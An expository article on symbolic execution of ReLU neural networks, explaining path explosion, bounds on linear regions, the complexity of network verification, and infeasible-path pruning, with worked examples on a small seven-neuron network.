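# Path explosion in symbolic execution of neural networks, and how it is contained

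## Neural networks as programs with branches

Symbolic execution analyzes a program by running it on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs. It follows both sides of every branch to build a complete list of what the program can do. Each additional branch can double the number of paths through the program, and this exponential growth is called path explosion. The most common textbook kind of neural network, rewritten as a program, has one branch for nearly every neuron, and even small networks have hundreds of neurons. Each path is a very simple computation, so the difficulty lies in the number of paths.

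### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the image might have. It consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function. Training sets the weights and biases, and symbolic execution analyzes the trained network, in which they are fixed.

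The activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive values and turns the rest into zero. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Without activation functions, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because the sums in each layer are an affine function of the layer before (a matrix times the input, plus a fixed vector), and a chain of affine functions is also affine. The ReLU removes this limit because it is not affine overall, though it is affine on each side of zero.

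Schlüter and Nolte (2023), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, explain the method with many small examples. The network that Schlüter and Nolte carry through most of their paper has two inputs, a and b, and seven ReLU neurons in two layers:

```
x1 = ReLU( a + 2b)        y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2)
x2 = ReLU( a − 2b)        y2 = ReLU(x1 − 6)
x3 = ReLU(−a − 2b)        y3 = ReLU(x4 − 6)
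x4 = ReLU(−a + 2b)        output = −y1 + 3·y2 + 3·y3
```

For the input a = 3, b = 0 the sums in the first layer are 3, 3, −3 and −3, and the ReLUs turn them into 3, 3, 0 and 0. The sums in the second layer are 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 4, 3 − 6 = −3 and 0 − 6 = −6, which become 4, 0 and 0. The output is −4.

### Running a program on symbols

*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a program that doubles its input x and does something special if the result is 12. A tester who tries numbers at random may never hit the special case. Symbolic execution treats x as an unknown. After the doubling, the program's variable holds 2x, and at the if-statement the analysis splits into two copies, one assuming 2x = 12 and the other 2x ≠ 12. The assumptions made along a path form its path condition. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a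 solution, then finds that x = 6 satisfies the first condition, which gives the tester an input that triggers the special case.

Symbolic execution dates from the 1970s. King (1975) presented it together with EFFIGY, an interactive debugging system, and Robert Boyer, Bernard Elspas and Karl Levitt described a similar system, SELECT, in the same year. King (1976), *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*, gives a fuller account. The path condition starts as "true". At an if-statement with test q, the engine checks whether the path condition already implies q or "not q". If it implies either, all inputs on this path go the same way and execution continues without splitting. Otherwise, some inputs go each way, and execution forks into two copies, one of which adds q to its path condition while the other adds "not q". According to *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2018), each copy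 carries the next statement, a store with a symbolic expression for every variable, and the path condition.

King concluded from this definition that every path the engine completes has at least one actual input that takes it, and that no input satisfies the conditions of two different paths. A path is feasible if at least one input satisfies its path condition. An engine that forks without King's check can produce infeasible paths.

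### From network to program

A network has no if-statements to begin with, but the ReLU supplies them. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, translate max(0, x) into "if x > 0 then return x, else return 0". A route through the network thereby becomes a route through a program, and each branch on it corresponds to a neuron that is on or off. Schlüter and Nolte state the translation as a few rules. Each layer is one affine assignment, which computes all of the layer's sums at once. After it comes one if-statement per ReLU, which sets a single component to zero unless it is positive. Their example becomes:

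```
(x1, x2, x3, x4) := (a + 2b, a − 2b, −a − 2b, −a + 2b)
if x1 ≤ 0 then x1 := 0
if x2 ≤ 0 then x2 := 0
if x3 ≤ 0 then x3 := 0
if x4 ≤ 0 then x4 := 0
(y1, y2, y3) := (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2, x1 − 6, x4 − 6)
if y1 ≤ 0 then y1 := 0
if y2 ≤ 0 then y2 := 0
if y3 ≤ 0 then y3 := 0
return −y1 + 3·y2 + 3·y3
```

The if-statements have no else-branches because a neuron that is on keeps its value. A sum of exactly zero can be assigned to either branch, since both give zero. One could also write all the ReLUs of a layer as a single case distinction, but a layer of n neurons would then need 2ⁿ cases instead of n if-statements. Using separate if-statements shortens the program but does not reduce the number of paths, so seven if-statements still allow up to 2⁷ = 128 paths.

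The activation pattern is the list of on/off states of all the ReLU neurons, and each pattern corresponds to one execution path. For example, the input (3, 0) produces the pattern on, on, off, off in the first layer and on, off, off in the second.

The same translation works for any activation function with finitely many affine pieces, such as the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of returning zero. *Towards Formal Explainability* (Schlüter, 2025) extends it to convolutional networks, max pooling and residual connections, all common in image classifiers. Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no affine pieces to branch on, so an analyst has to replace them with a piecewise affine approximation and account for the error.

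### One path in detail

In ordinary programs the symbolic expressions tend to grow as the execution goes on. In a ReLU network they do not. Suppose that at some point on a path the store holds Wx + c, where x is the input vector, W a matrix and c a vector. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix V and adds a vector d, the new store is

V(Wx + c) + d = (VW)x + (Vc + d),

which is again one matrix and one vector. An if-statement changes nothing when its neuron is on, and when the neuron is off it overwrites one row of the matrix and one entry of the vector with zeros. However deep the network, then, the engine only ever has to keep a matrix and a bias vector for each path, plus the path condition.

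On the path of the input (3, 0), the engine meets these sums and records these conditions:

| Neuron | Sum on this path | Value at (3, 0) | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | a + 2b | 3 | a + 2b > 0 |
| x2 | a − 2b | 3 | a − 2b > 0 |
| x3 | −a − 2b | −3 | −a − 2b ≤ 0 |
| x4 | −a + 2b | −3 | −a + 2b ≤ 0 |
| y1 | 2a − 2 | 4 | 2a − 2 > 0 |
| y2 | a + 2b − 6 | −3 | a + 2b − 6 ≤ 0 |
| y3 | −6 | −6 | −6 ≤ 0 |

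The two active neurons contribute (a + 2b) + (a − 2b) to the row for y1, and b cancels. Only y1 reaches the output, so on this path the network equals −2a + 2, which gives −4 at a = 3, as before. The formula holds for every input that satisfies the seven conditions. Three of them are redundant, because the conditions for x3 and x4 follow from those for x1 and x2, and −6 ≤ 0 is always true.

The remaining inputs form a linear region, a set on which the network computes a single affine function. Its edges are straight because every condition is a linear inequality in a and b. Moving the input from (3, 0) to (7, 0) switches on one neuron, y2, which adds 3(a + 2b − 6) to the output, so the network now computes a + 6b − 16. Both formulas give −10 at (6, 0), on the border between the two regions. The pieces always meet without a jump because the ReLU is continuous.

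Since a path condition is a system of linear inequalities, a linear program (LP) can check whether the path is feasible. An LP optimises a linear function under linear inequalities and can be solved in polynomial time. LPs don't allow strict inequalities, so the check adds a variable t with t ≤ 1, requires the sum of every neuron that is on to be at least t and the sum of every neuron that is off to be at most 0, and maximises t. The path is feasible exactly when the maximum is positive. For example, a path on which x1 and x3 are both on requires a + 2b ≥ t and −a − 2b ≥ t. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 2t, so t cannot be positive and no input takes the path.

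Linear conditions are much easier to handle than the ones King started with. The tests in King's small language compare polynomials over the integers with zero, and King noted that the theorem proving this requires is mechanically impossible in general. For linear conditions, SELECT could already compute sample inputs in 1975.

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) combines all the paths of a network into one structure, called a typed affine decision structure (TADS). A basic TADS is a decision tree with a linear inequality at every fork and an affine function at every leaf. It gives the same output as the network for every input.

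### What differs from ordinary software

Bailey and Nicholas describe what makes ordinary programs hard to execute symbolically. The number of times a loop runs may depend on the input, which can create infinitely many paths. Programs read files and communicate with devices, whose behaviour the engine has to imitate. Threads run in no fixed order. A ReLU network of the kind above has none of these features. As Schlüter and Nolte point out, it has no loops or side effects and contains only linear conditions and assignments. The tree of paths is finite, and every path passes through the same number of if-statements.

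A neural network has a branch for every ReLU, whereas most statements in ordinary code are not branches. Each branch condition can also involve all the inputs, so for an image of 784 pixels, a single condition may be an inequality in 784 unknowns.

Floating-point rounding is a problem for symbolic execution of networks, as it is for ordinary software. The matrices and LPs above treat all numbers as exact, but computers round them when running a network, so a property proved for the exact network can still be violated because of rounding. Bailey and Nicholas count floating-point arithmetic among the open problems of symbolic execution in general.

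### What the analysis is for

The most demanding use is verification: proving that a network has some property for all inputs in a set. Schlüter and Nolte give the usual form of the question as

for all x: pre(x) implies post(N(x)).

Here N is the network, the precondition pre specifies which inputs to consider, and the postcondition post is what their outputs must satisfy. The precondition matters because an image classifier accepts any grid of numbers, including noise, and Schlüter remarks that one can probably find counterexamples to almost any property among such meaningless inputs. Schlüter's version of the question restricts the inputs to a finite number of bounded regions with flat sides, so an analyst can treat each region separately.

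The engine searches each path for a counterexample, an input that satisfies both pre and the path condition but violates post. If pre and the violation of post are also linear inequalities, this search is another LP. In the small network, take the box 2 ≤ a ≤ 8, −½ ≤ b ≤ ½ and the claim that the output never exceeds −2. Only y2 of the seven neurons switches within the box, which leaves two feasible paths. Where a + 2b ≤ 6, the output is −2a + 2, which is at most −2 because a is at least 2. Where a + 2b > 6, the output is a + 6b − 16, which is at most 8 + 3 − 16 = −5. The claim therefore holds for the infinitely many inputs in the box, which testing inputs one at a time could not establish. If the claim were instead that the output never exceeds −3, solving the LP for the first path would give a counterexample such as (2, 0), where the output is −2.

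An adversarial input differs only slightly from one that the network classifies correctly, but receives a different label. Searching for adversarial inputs means searching for counterexamples to a property where pre limits the input to a small neighbourhood of a given image and post requires the label to stay the same. Gopinath and colleagues found one by turning a single pixel black in an image of a handwritten 3, which their network then labelled an 8.

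Explaining a network's decisions takes less work, because the affine function of a single path shows how each input variable affects the output within that path's region. Around (3, 0) the small network computes −2a + 2, so b has no influence there, which is hard to guess from the weights. Questions about the network as a whole require the whole tree. Schlüter and colleagues use it to decide whether two networks compute the same function, or never differ by more than a chosen amount. The tree also contains the exact inputs on which the networks differ.

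A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or refutes every property. Testing on samples is incomplete because it can refute a property but cannot prove one for a continuous range of inputs. Symbolic execution of a ReLU network is both sound and complete in exact arithmetic with linear pre- and postconditions, because the number of paths is finite and an LP can decide each one. But completeness requires the engine to account for every path, and Schlüter and Nolte concede that an exhaustive run is almost always infeasible for networks of practical interest.

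## Why the number of paths grows exponentially

The number of paths through a network's program depends only on the number of neurons. The number of feasible paths also depends on the number of inputs, how the neurons are arranged in layers, and the weights.

### Branches in sequence multiply

The neurons in a layer compute in parallel, but the program executes their if-statements one after another. Each if-statement doubles the number of paths, so n of them give 2ⁿ paths. The path counts of successive layers multiply. In the small network, the four if-statements in the first layer give 2⁴ = 16 paths, and each of these splits into 2³ = 8 at the three if-statements in the second layer, for a total of 16 × 8 = 128.

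The arrangement of the branches matters as much as their number. In an "if, else if, else if" chain, the program reaches each test only when the previous one fails, so n tests give only n + 1 paths. A ReLU program is at the other extreme, because it runs every if-statement regardless of the outcomes of the others. Schlüter and Nolte estimate that most networks of interest have at least 100 neurons, which means at least 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ paths. An engine that solved a billion LPs per second would need about 40 trillion years to check each path once.

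For an activation function with k affine pieces, each neuron splits every path into k, so n neurons give kⁿ paths. The hard hyperbolic tangent, for example, returns −1 for inputs below −1, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. It has three pieces, so seven such neurons allow 3⁷ = 2,187 paths. The same count applies to maxout units, which output the largest of k affine functions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar et al., 2014) notes that a layer of m maxout units has at most kᵐ linear regions.

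A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time, applying the same neurons at every step to the new element and the network's previous state. Schlüter unrolls such networks by writing out a copy of the neurons for every step. With n ReLU neurons and T steps, the program has nT branches and 2ⁿᵀ paths, so the number of paths grows without limit as the sequence gets longer. Seven neurons and ten steps already allow 2⁷⁰ paths, or about 10²¹.

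A network with smooth activation functions has only one path, but its output is a nested nonlinear expression, which an LP cannot handle. Schlüter and Nolte consider symbolic execution impossible for such networks in general. A piecewise affine approximation makes LPs usable but brings back the kⁿ paths, and a closer approximation needs a larger k.

### What a single layer can do

Many of the 2ⁿ paths may be infeasible, and for a single layer geometry explains why. The inputs at which a neuron's sum is exactly zero form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line for two inputs or a plane for three. The neuron is on for inputs on one side of the hyperplane and off for inputs on the other. The layer's n hyperplanes therefore cut the input space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one pattern of the layer, apart from patterns that occur only on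 the hyperplanes themselves. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) used this correspondence for an early count of the regions of ReLU networks.

For two inputs, one can count the cells by drawing the lines one at a time. The m-th line crosses each of the m − 1 earlier lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most m pieces. Each piece cuts one existing cell in two, so the m-th line adds at most m cells. Starting from one cell, ten lines give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 cells. A layer of ten neurons with two inputs thus has at most 56 such patterns, although its program has 1,024 paths.

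The argument carries over to d inputs. A new hyperplane is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the earlier hyperplanes cut into pieces, and each piece adds one cell. If R(n, d) is the largest possible number of cells, then R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1), and the solution is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of n things. Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that hyperplanes reach this number when they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet in a point. The number of inputs makes an enormous difference:

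| Inputs | 10 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 101 |
| 2 | 56 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 176 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 638 | about 79 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

For a fixed number of inputs d, the count grows only polynomially with the number of neurons n, roughly as nᵈ/d!. But when d is at least n, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2ⁿ. If the neurons' weight vectors are also linearly independent, some input produces any given list of weighted sums, so every pattern occurs. An image classifier with 784 pixels and a first layer of 100 neurons can have all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, though limiting the pixels to their permitted range may exclude some.

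The weights can also keep the count below the maximum. The four first-layer neurons of the small network could produce 11 cells but produce only four. The sums for x3 and x4 are the negatives of the sums for x1 and x2, respectively, so the four neurons have only two distinct lines among them.

### What depth adds

A neuron in a later layer also has a border where its sum is zero. The border is straight within each cell of the earlier layers but can bend where it enters another cell. A bent border can cross the same line several times, so the hyperplane formula no longer limits the number of cells.

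A network with a single input shows how far this can go. Its first layer has two neurons, and the next layer combines their outputs as

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

For x between 0 and ½ only the first neuron is on, and t(x) = 2x. Above ½ both are on, and t(x) = 2x − 4x + 2 = 2 − 2x. The graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which is why this function has the name tent map. Now let the result pass through another copy of the same layer. The first neuron of each copy is on except at isolated points, so only the second neuron matters:

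| x between | Second neuron, layer 1 | Second neuron, layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and ¼ | off | off | 4x |
| ¼ and ½ | off | on | 2 − 4x |
| ½ and ¾ | on | on | 4x − 2 |
| ¾ and 1 | on | off | 4 − 4x |

Each additional layer splits every interval in half. With L layers, the network has 2L neurons and its program has 4ᴸ paths, of which 2ᴸ are feasible, each on an interval of length 1/2ᴸ. Ten layers with 20 neurons in total therefore have 1,024 feasible paths, and a hundred layers have 2¹⁰⁰. A single layer of 20 neurons with one input has at most 21. An engine that discards every infeasible path still has exponentially many left, so discarding them cannot eliminate path explosion in general.

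Montúfar and colleagues describe what happens here as folding. The layer maps both halves of the interval onto the whole of it, so whatever the later layers do, they do once in each half. To extend the idea to d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide the neurons of each layer into d groups and let each group fold one input. For a network with L layers of widths n₁, …, n_L, all at least d, they obtain a function with at least

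⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋ᵈ × R(n_L, d)

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With two inputs and layers of four and three neurons, as in the small network, two neurons fold a and two fold b. This gives 2² = 4 squares with identical behaviour, and the last three neurons cut each of them into seven pieces. Some network of this shape therefore has at least 28 regions. For layers of equal width and a fixed number of inputs, the bound grows polynomially with the width but exponentially with the number of layers.

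Montúfar and colleagues point out that a sufficiently small change to these weights preserves all the regions, since each has a positive volume, so weights drawn at random have some chance, perhaps a tiny one, of producing as many. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, prove more generally that for almost every choice of weights in a network without biases, no sufficiently small change adds or removes a pattern that occurs on a full-dimensional region. Slightly perturbing a trained network's weights is therefore not a way to remove its paths.

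An upper bound comes from Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Where only k neurons of some layer are on, all the later sums depend on at most k independent quantities, so the later neurons can cut that cell only as hyperplanes cut a space of k dimensions. Adding up the possibilities gives a maximum of

Σ C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L),

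where the sum runs over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L from 0 upwards such that each j_l is at most d, at most n_l, and at most n_i − j_i for every earlier layer i. For the shape of the small network, this comes to 11 × 7 = 77. When there is only one input and every layer has at least three neurons, the exact maximum is (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1). Ten layers of three neurons can then have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 regions, compared with 31 for the same 30 neurons in one layer.

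With many inputs, the advantage of depth disappears, because a single layer of n neurons can already have all 2ⁿ patterns, while in a deep network the neurons that are off restrict the layers after them. This restriction helps little, since the bound for two layers of 11 neurons is still 2,449,868 regions, or 58 percent of 2²². Serra and colleagues also show that a network with layers of width n can have on the order of 2^(2N/3) regions, where N is the total number of neurons, if it has at least n/3 inputs.

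Serra and colleagues also used a solver to count the regions in trained networks. They split 22 neurons between two layers in different ways and trained ten networks for each split on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The bound falls when the narrower layer comes first, and the counts followed much the same pattern.

### Patterns and linear regions

The bounds above are about regions, but an engine explores patterns, and the two numbers can differ. The small network has four different counts:

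| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Paths through the program | 128 |
| Patterns that at least one input produces | 24 |
| Patterns that occur on a set with positive area | 13 |
| Linear regions | 10 |

Strictly speaking, the 24 patterns in the second row are the feasible paths. Eleven of them occur only on the lines a + 2b = 0 and a − 2b = 0. For example, on the first line the sums for x1 and x3 are both zero, so both neurons are off, and this combination occurs nowhere else. An engine can leave out these eleven paths because the network is continuous, so the formula for a neighbouring region also gives the right output on the line. That leaves 13 paths, the same as the number of leaves in the tree that Schlüter and Nolte draw for the network.

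The 13 patterns give only 10 linear regions because four patterns around the origin differ in which first-layer neurons are on but have no second-layer neurons on. The output is 0 for all four, so together they form one linear region, the rectangle −1 ≤ a ≤ 1, −½ ≤ b ≤ ½. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, give this as one way patterns can outnumber regions, since differences before a layer that is entirely off no longer affect the output. Two neighbouring patterns can also compute the same function by coincidence, but Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for weights without special relations, most patterns lie in different linear regions.

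Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a region in use. Two count patterns, and differ in whether they include patterns with no volume. The other four consider only the network's function and differ in whether a region must be convex, connected or open. The pattern counts are never smaller than the others. A lower bound on regions, such as the 28 above, is therefore also a lower bound on paths, but an upper bound on regions need not be an upper bound on paths. The bound of Serra and colleagues does cover patterns with positive volume. Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in earlier papers to confusion between the definitions. In one case, an algorithm counts a different kind of region from the one its author intended.

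### How many patterns typical networks have

The tent map needs carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick asked how many patterns a ReLU network has on average when its weights are random, as they are before training. For N neurons and d inputs, their theorem limits the expected number of patterns per unit of volume, in any sufficiently large cube of inputs, to

(T·N)ᵈ / d!  if N ≥ d,  and 2ᴺ if N ≤ d.

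The depth of the network does not appear in the formula, although it can influence the constant T. For the input space as a whole, Hanin and Rolnick give a heuristic argument that the average is at most about Nᵈ/d!, the number for a single layer of N neurons. The theorem assumes that:

- the weights are random and have a joint probability density;
- the biases also have a density, even when all the weights are known;
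- the gradient of every neuron's sum stays moderate on average, in the sense that the expected m-th power of its length is at most Cᵐ for some constant C, at every input and for every m;
- the density of any k biases, given all the other weights and biases, is at most Bᵏ for some constant B.

T depends only on B and C. The theorem also requires that no two connections share a weight, which excludes convolutional and recurrent networks. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for convolutional networks but have not checked the details.

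The case of one input shows why the average is so low. A new pattern begins only where some neuron's sum crosses zero, so the number of patterns is at most one more than the number of crossings. A neuron's sum can cross zero many times only if its slopes are steep or its bias happens to lie within a narrow band of oscillation. Random weights of the usual size rarely produce either condition, but the tent map has both. The slope of its sums doubles with every layer, so the constant C grows exponentially with depth, and the bias of its second neuron is exactly in the middle of the range.

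Training could in principle move the weights towards such an arrangement, and the theorem does not guarantee that B and C stay small. In experiments, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST and counted the patterns along straight lines through the space of images. They found about 96 per line, roughly one per neuron, and the number stayed close to this throughout training. On a line the network effectively has one input, so the formula of Serra and colleagues gives an upper bound of 33³ = 35,937 patterns.

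Hanin and Rolnick then tried to increase the number of patterns by training networks to memorise random labels, a task for which many regions should help. They used networks of the same size with two inputs, whose programs have 2⁹⁶ paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸. These networks started with about 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns, and memorisation increased this only by a small factor. Neither the learning rate nor the scale of the initial weights made much difference.

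For networks with few inputs, the theorem's limit is far below 2ᴺ. With five inputs and 300 neurons, Nᵈ/d! is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰. The theorem helps very little with many inputs, because d is the exponent. For 784 pixels and up to 784 neurons, its limit is 2ᴺ. At 1,000 neurons, Nᵈ/d! exceeds 10⁴²¹, so it places no restriction on the program's 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ paths. At 10,000 neurons, it is far below 2ᴺ but still above 10¹²⁰⁵. The MNIST experiments do not contradict this, since they counted patterns only on lines and planes within the 784-dimensional input space. The theorem also limits only the average, so an individual network can have many more patterns.

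### Why no method is fast on every network

Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that no method can quickly verify every ReLU network. The large number of paths does not establish this by itself, since a method might not need to go through them. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem remains NP-complete even with a single hidden layer of neurons between input and output.

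NP is the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for one of them would give such a method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding a counterexample belongs to NP because, given its activation pattern, one can confirm that it exists by solving a single LP. The difficult part is finding the right pattern among exponentially many.

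To show that the problem is also among the hardest, one translates another NP-complete problem into it. A construction by Stargalla and colleagues starts from satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "p or not q", all of which must hold. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and one neuron per clause. For "p or not q", the neuron computes

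ReLU(1 − p − (1 − q)),

which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it does not. If some choice satisfies the formula, all these neurons output 0 for it.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, which can make every clause neuron output 0 even when the formula is unsatisfiable. For example, the four clauses "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q" cannot all hold, yet at p = q = ½ all four neurons output 0. Stargalla and colleagues therefore add four neurons per variable, which together compute a penalty that is zero at 0 and 1 and negative everywhere else. A final ReLU receives the sum of the penalties and a small constant, minus the outputs of the clause neurons. With n variables and a constant of 1/(n + 1), the network's output is positive for some input if the formula is satisfiable and 0 for every input if it is not. A fast method for verifying that the output is never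 positive would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

The same network can be used to show that even deciding whether a network's function has more than one linear region is NP-complete for two hidden layers, under the four definitions of a linear region that depend only on the function. With one hidden layer, this can be decided in polynomial time. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function also takes polynomial time with one hidden layer, but for any fixed number of hidden layers from two upwards it is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

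Stargalla and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the running time from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has at most three literals. If the conjecture is true, any algorithm that decides whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region needs time at least exponential in the number of inputs.

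Counting the regions exactly is harder still. Under all six definitions, it is #P-hard even for one hidden layer, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a satisfiability problem. Under the four function-based definitions, even a rough estimate is hard to compute. For networks with three or more hidden layers and n inputs, it is NP-hard to guarantee an estimate that never exceeds the true number and is always more than 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of it. The proof uses networks that have one region if a formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it is satisfiable, so such an estimate would be enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. In general, therefore, there is no quick way to compute in advance how large an engine's task will be.

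A program can count the patterns in polynomial space by testing each of the 2ᴺ candidates with LPs and keeping only a running total, so memory is less of an obstacle than time. The hardness results rest on networks built to encode logical formulas, so they do not apply to every network. Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for faster counting algorithms for networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, since Hanin and Rolnick's findings indicate that these have fewer regions.

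## Discarding paths that no input can take

Infeasible-path elimination removes a path from the tree when no input satisfies its path condition. The remaining tree computes the same function, because no input reached the removed leaves. The technique saves the most work when the engine detects a contradiction early, while the path still has many branches ahead.

### One contradiction removes a subtree

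A path condition only gains inequalities as execution proceeds. If those collected so far contradict each other, adding more cannot resolve the contradiction, so every continuation of the path is also infeasible and the engine can drop the whole subtree after one check. Schlüter gives the example of a balanced tree with an infeasible path at its second level, where one deletion removes a quarter of the tree.

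In the small network, the tests for x1 and x2 divide the plane along the lines a + 2b = 0 and a − 2b = 0, and all four combinations of outcomes are possible. The sum for x3 is the negative of the sum for x1, so exactly one of the two neurons is on, except where both sums are zero. One outcome of the x3 test is therefore impossible on each of the four paths, which rules out the 2⁴ = 16 ways of continuing from that outcome through the last four neurons. This removes 4 × 16 = 64 of the 128 paths. The sum for x4 is the negative of the sum for x2, so the x4 test removes another 4 × 8 = 32.

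Only 4 of the 16 first-layer patterns survive, and each has eight continuations through the second layer. Of these 32 paths, 13 are feasible:

| First-layer neurons that are on | Part of the plane | Feasible paths |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | right of both lines | 3 |
| x1 and x4 | above both lines | 5 |
| x2 and x3 | below both lines | 2 |
| x3 and x4 | left of both lines | 3 |

The lower part has the fewest paths because x1 and x4 are both off there. The sums for y2 and y3 are then −6 everywhere, and only y1 can still switch.

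These counts leave out the eleven paths that inputs take only on the two lines. The engine can exclude these paths by tightening its LP to require the sum of every neuron that is off to be at most −t instead of at most 0. The conditions for x1 and x3 both being off then contradict each other, as do those for both being on, so the engine discards the path. A neuron whose sum is constantly zero on some path needs an exception, because it would fail the conditions for both on and off. The engine can treat it as off.

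When only one outcome of a test is feasible, the test is redundant, because every input that reaches it goes the same way. The engine can delete the test and attach the surviving child in its place. After this step, the tree of the small network has 13 leaves and 12 tests, and none of the tests is about x3 or x4.

### One linear program per test

An engine that builds the full tree and checks only the leaves needs 128 LPs for the small network and gains nothing from early contradictions. Checking every node from the top down finds the contradictions early, but a tree with n leaves has 2n − 2 nodes below the root, so the number of LPs nearly doubles if most nodes turn out to be feasible. Schlüter's algorithm avoids the extra LPs by storing, for each feasible node, one input that satisfies its path condition. This input is the node's witness. At each test, the engine does the following:

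1. It computes the neuron's sum at the witness. The sign shows which of the two children the witness satisfies. That child is feasible, and it inherits the witness without an LP.
2. It solves an LP for the other child. If the LP has a solution, the child is feasible and the solution becomes its witness.
3. If the LP has no solution, the engine deletes the child and everything below it.

Evaluating a sum at one point takes almost no computation compared with solving an LP. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 tests, each of which needs one LP. Finding the first witness takes one more, for a total of n.

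Suppose the engine starts on the small network with the witness (3, 0). The sum for x1 is 3, so the "on" child inherits the witness, and an LP for the "off" child finds, say, (−3, 0). On the path where x1 is on, the sum for x2 at (3, 0) is also 3, so the "on" child inherits the witness, and the LP for the "off" child finds an input such as (0, 3). At the test for x3, the sum at (3, 0) is −3, so the "off" child inherits the witness. The LP for the "on" child has no solution, so the engine deletes 16 paths.

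If the engine prunes this way as it goes, it reaches 33 tests and solves one LP at each. Twelve of the LPs each yield a new feasible path, which makes 13 paths including the one the engine started on. The other 21 yield a contradiction. Without witnesses, the engine would solve two LPs per test, or 66 in all. Occasionally a witness lies exactly on a neuron's border, and then both children need an LP.

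The same reasoning limits the work for any network. Every feasible prefix extends to at least one complete feasible path, so no level of the pruned tree has more nodes than there are complete feasible paths. A network with N neurons and F feasible paths therefore needs roughly N × F LPs at most, and F may be far below 2ᴺ.

Schlüter also discusses how to solve each LP quickly. Many solvers first look for any valid solution and then improve it step by step. To check only whether a solution exists, the engine can give the solver a constant objective, which makes the second phase unnecessary. It can instead compute the largest ball that fits inside the region. This requires one extra variable and the second phase, but the ball's radius measures how thick the region is, and its centre is a witness well away from the borders. Depth-first order also helps, because it needs less memory than breadth-first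 order and because some solvers can add one inequality to an LP they have just solved and reuse most of the work.

### How much pruning removes in trained networks

Schlüter measured the effect on 3,000 networks with two to four layers of 5 to 20 neurons. The networks were trained on six small datasets with 4 inputs (measurements of iris flowers and of banknotes) to 30 (breast cancer diagnoses). For each combination of dataset and architecture, Schlüter trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, built their trees layer by layer, and pruned after each layer.

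The measure is the percentage of nodes at each level that remain after pruning. It lies between 50 and 100 percent, since at least one outcome of every test is feasible. At 100 percent, the level has twice as many nodes as the one before, and at 50 percent it has the same number. Each level starts from a tree that Schlüter had already pruned, so the figures understate the total reduction. An infeasible node left in at level 10 would have about a million descendants at level 30. If 60 percent of the nodes remained at every level, a tree with 30 levels would have 1.2³⁰ ≈ 237 leaves instead of about a billion.

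All the architectures had infeasible paths, and their share increased with depth. One explanation is that every test that splits a region leaves smaller pieces, and fewer of the later neurons' borders pass through a small piece. In the first layer, infeasible paths appeared only once the layer had more neurons than the network had inputs. The same happens in the small network, which has two inputs. Its first two neurons split every path, and the third is the first to cause a contradiction.

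Narrow layers also cause contradictions in the layers after them, because later neurons cannot recover the dimensions that the narrow layer has removed. The upper bound of Serra and colleagues is based on this effect.

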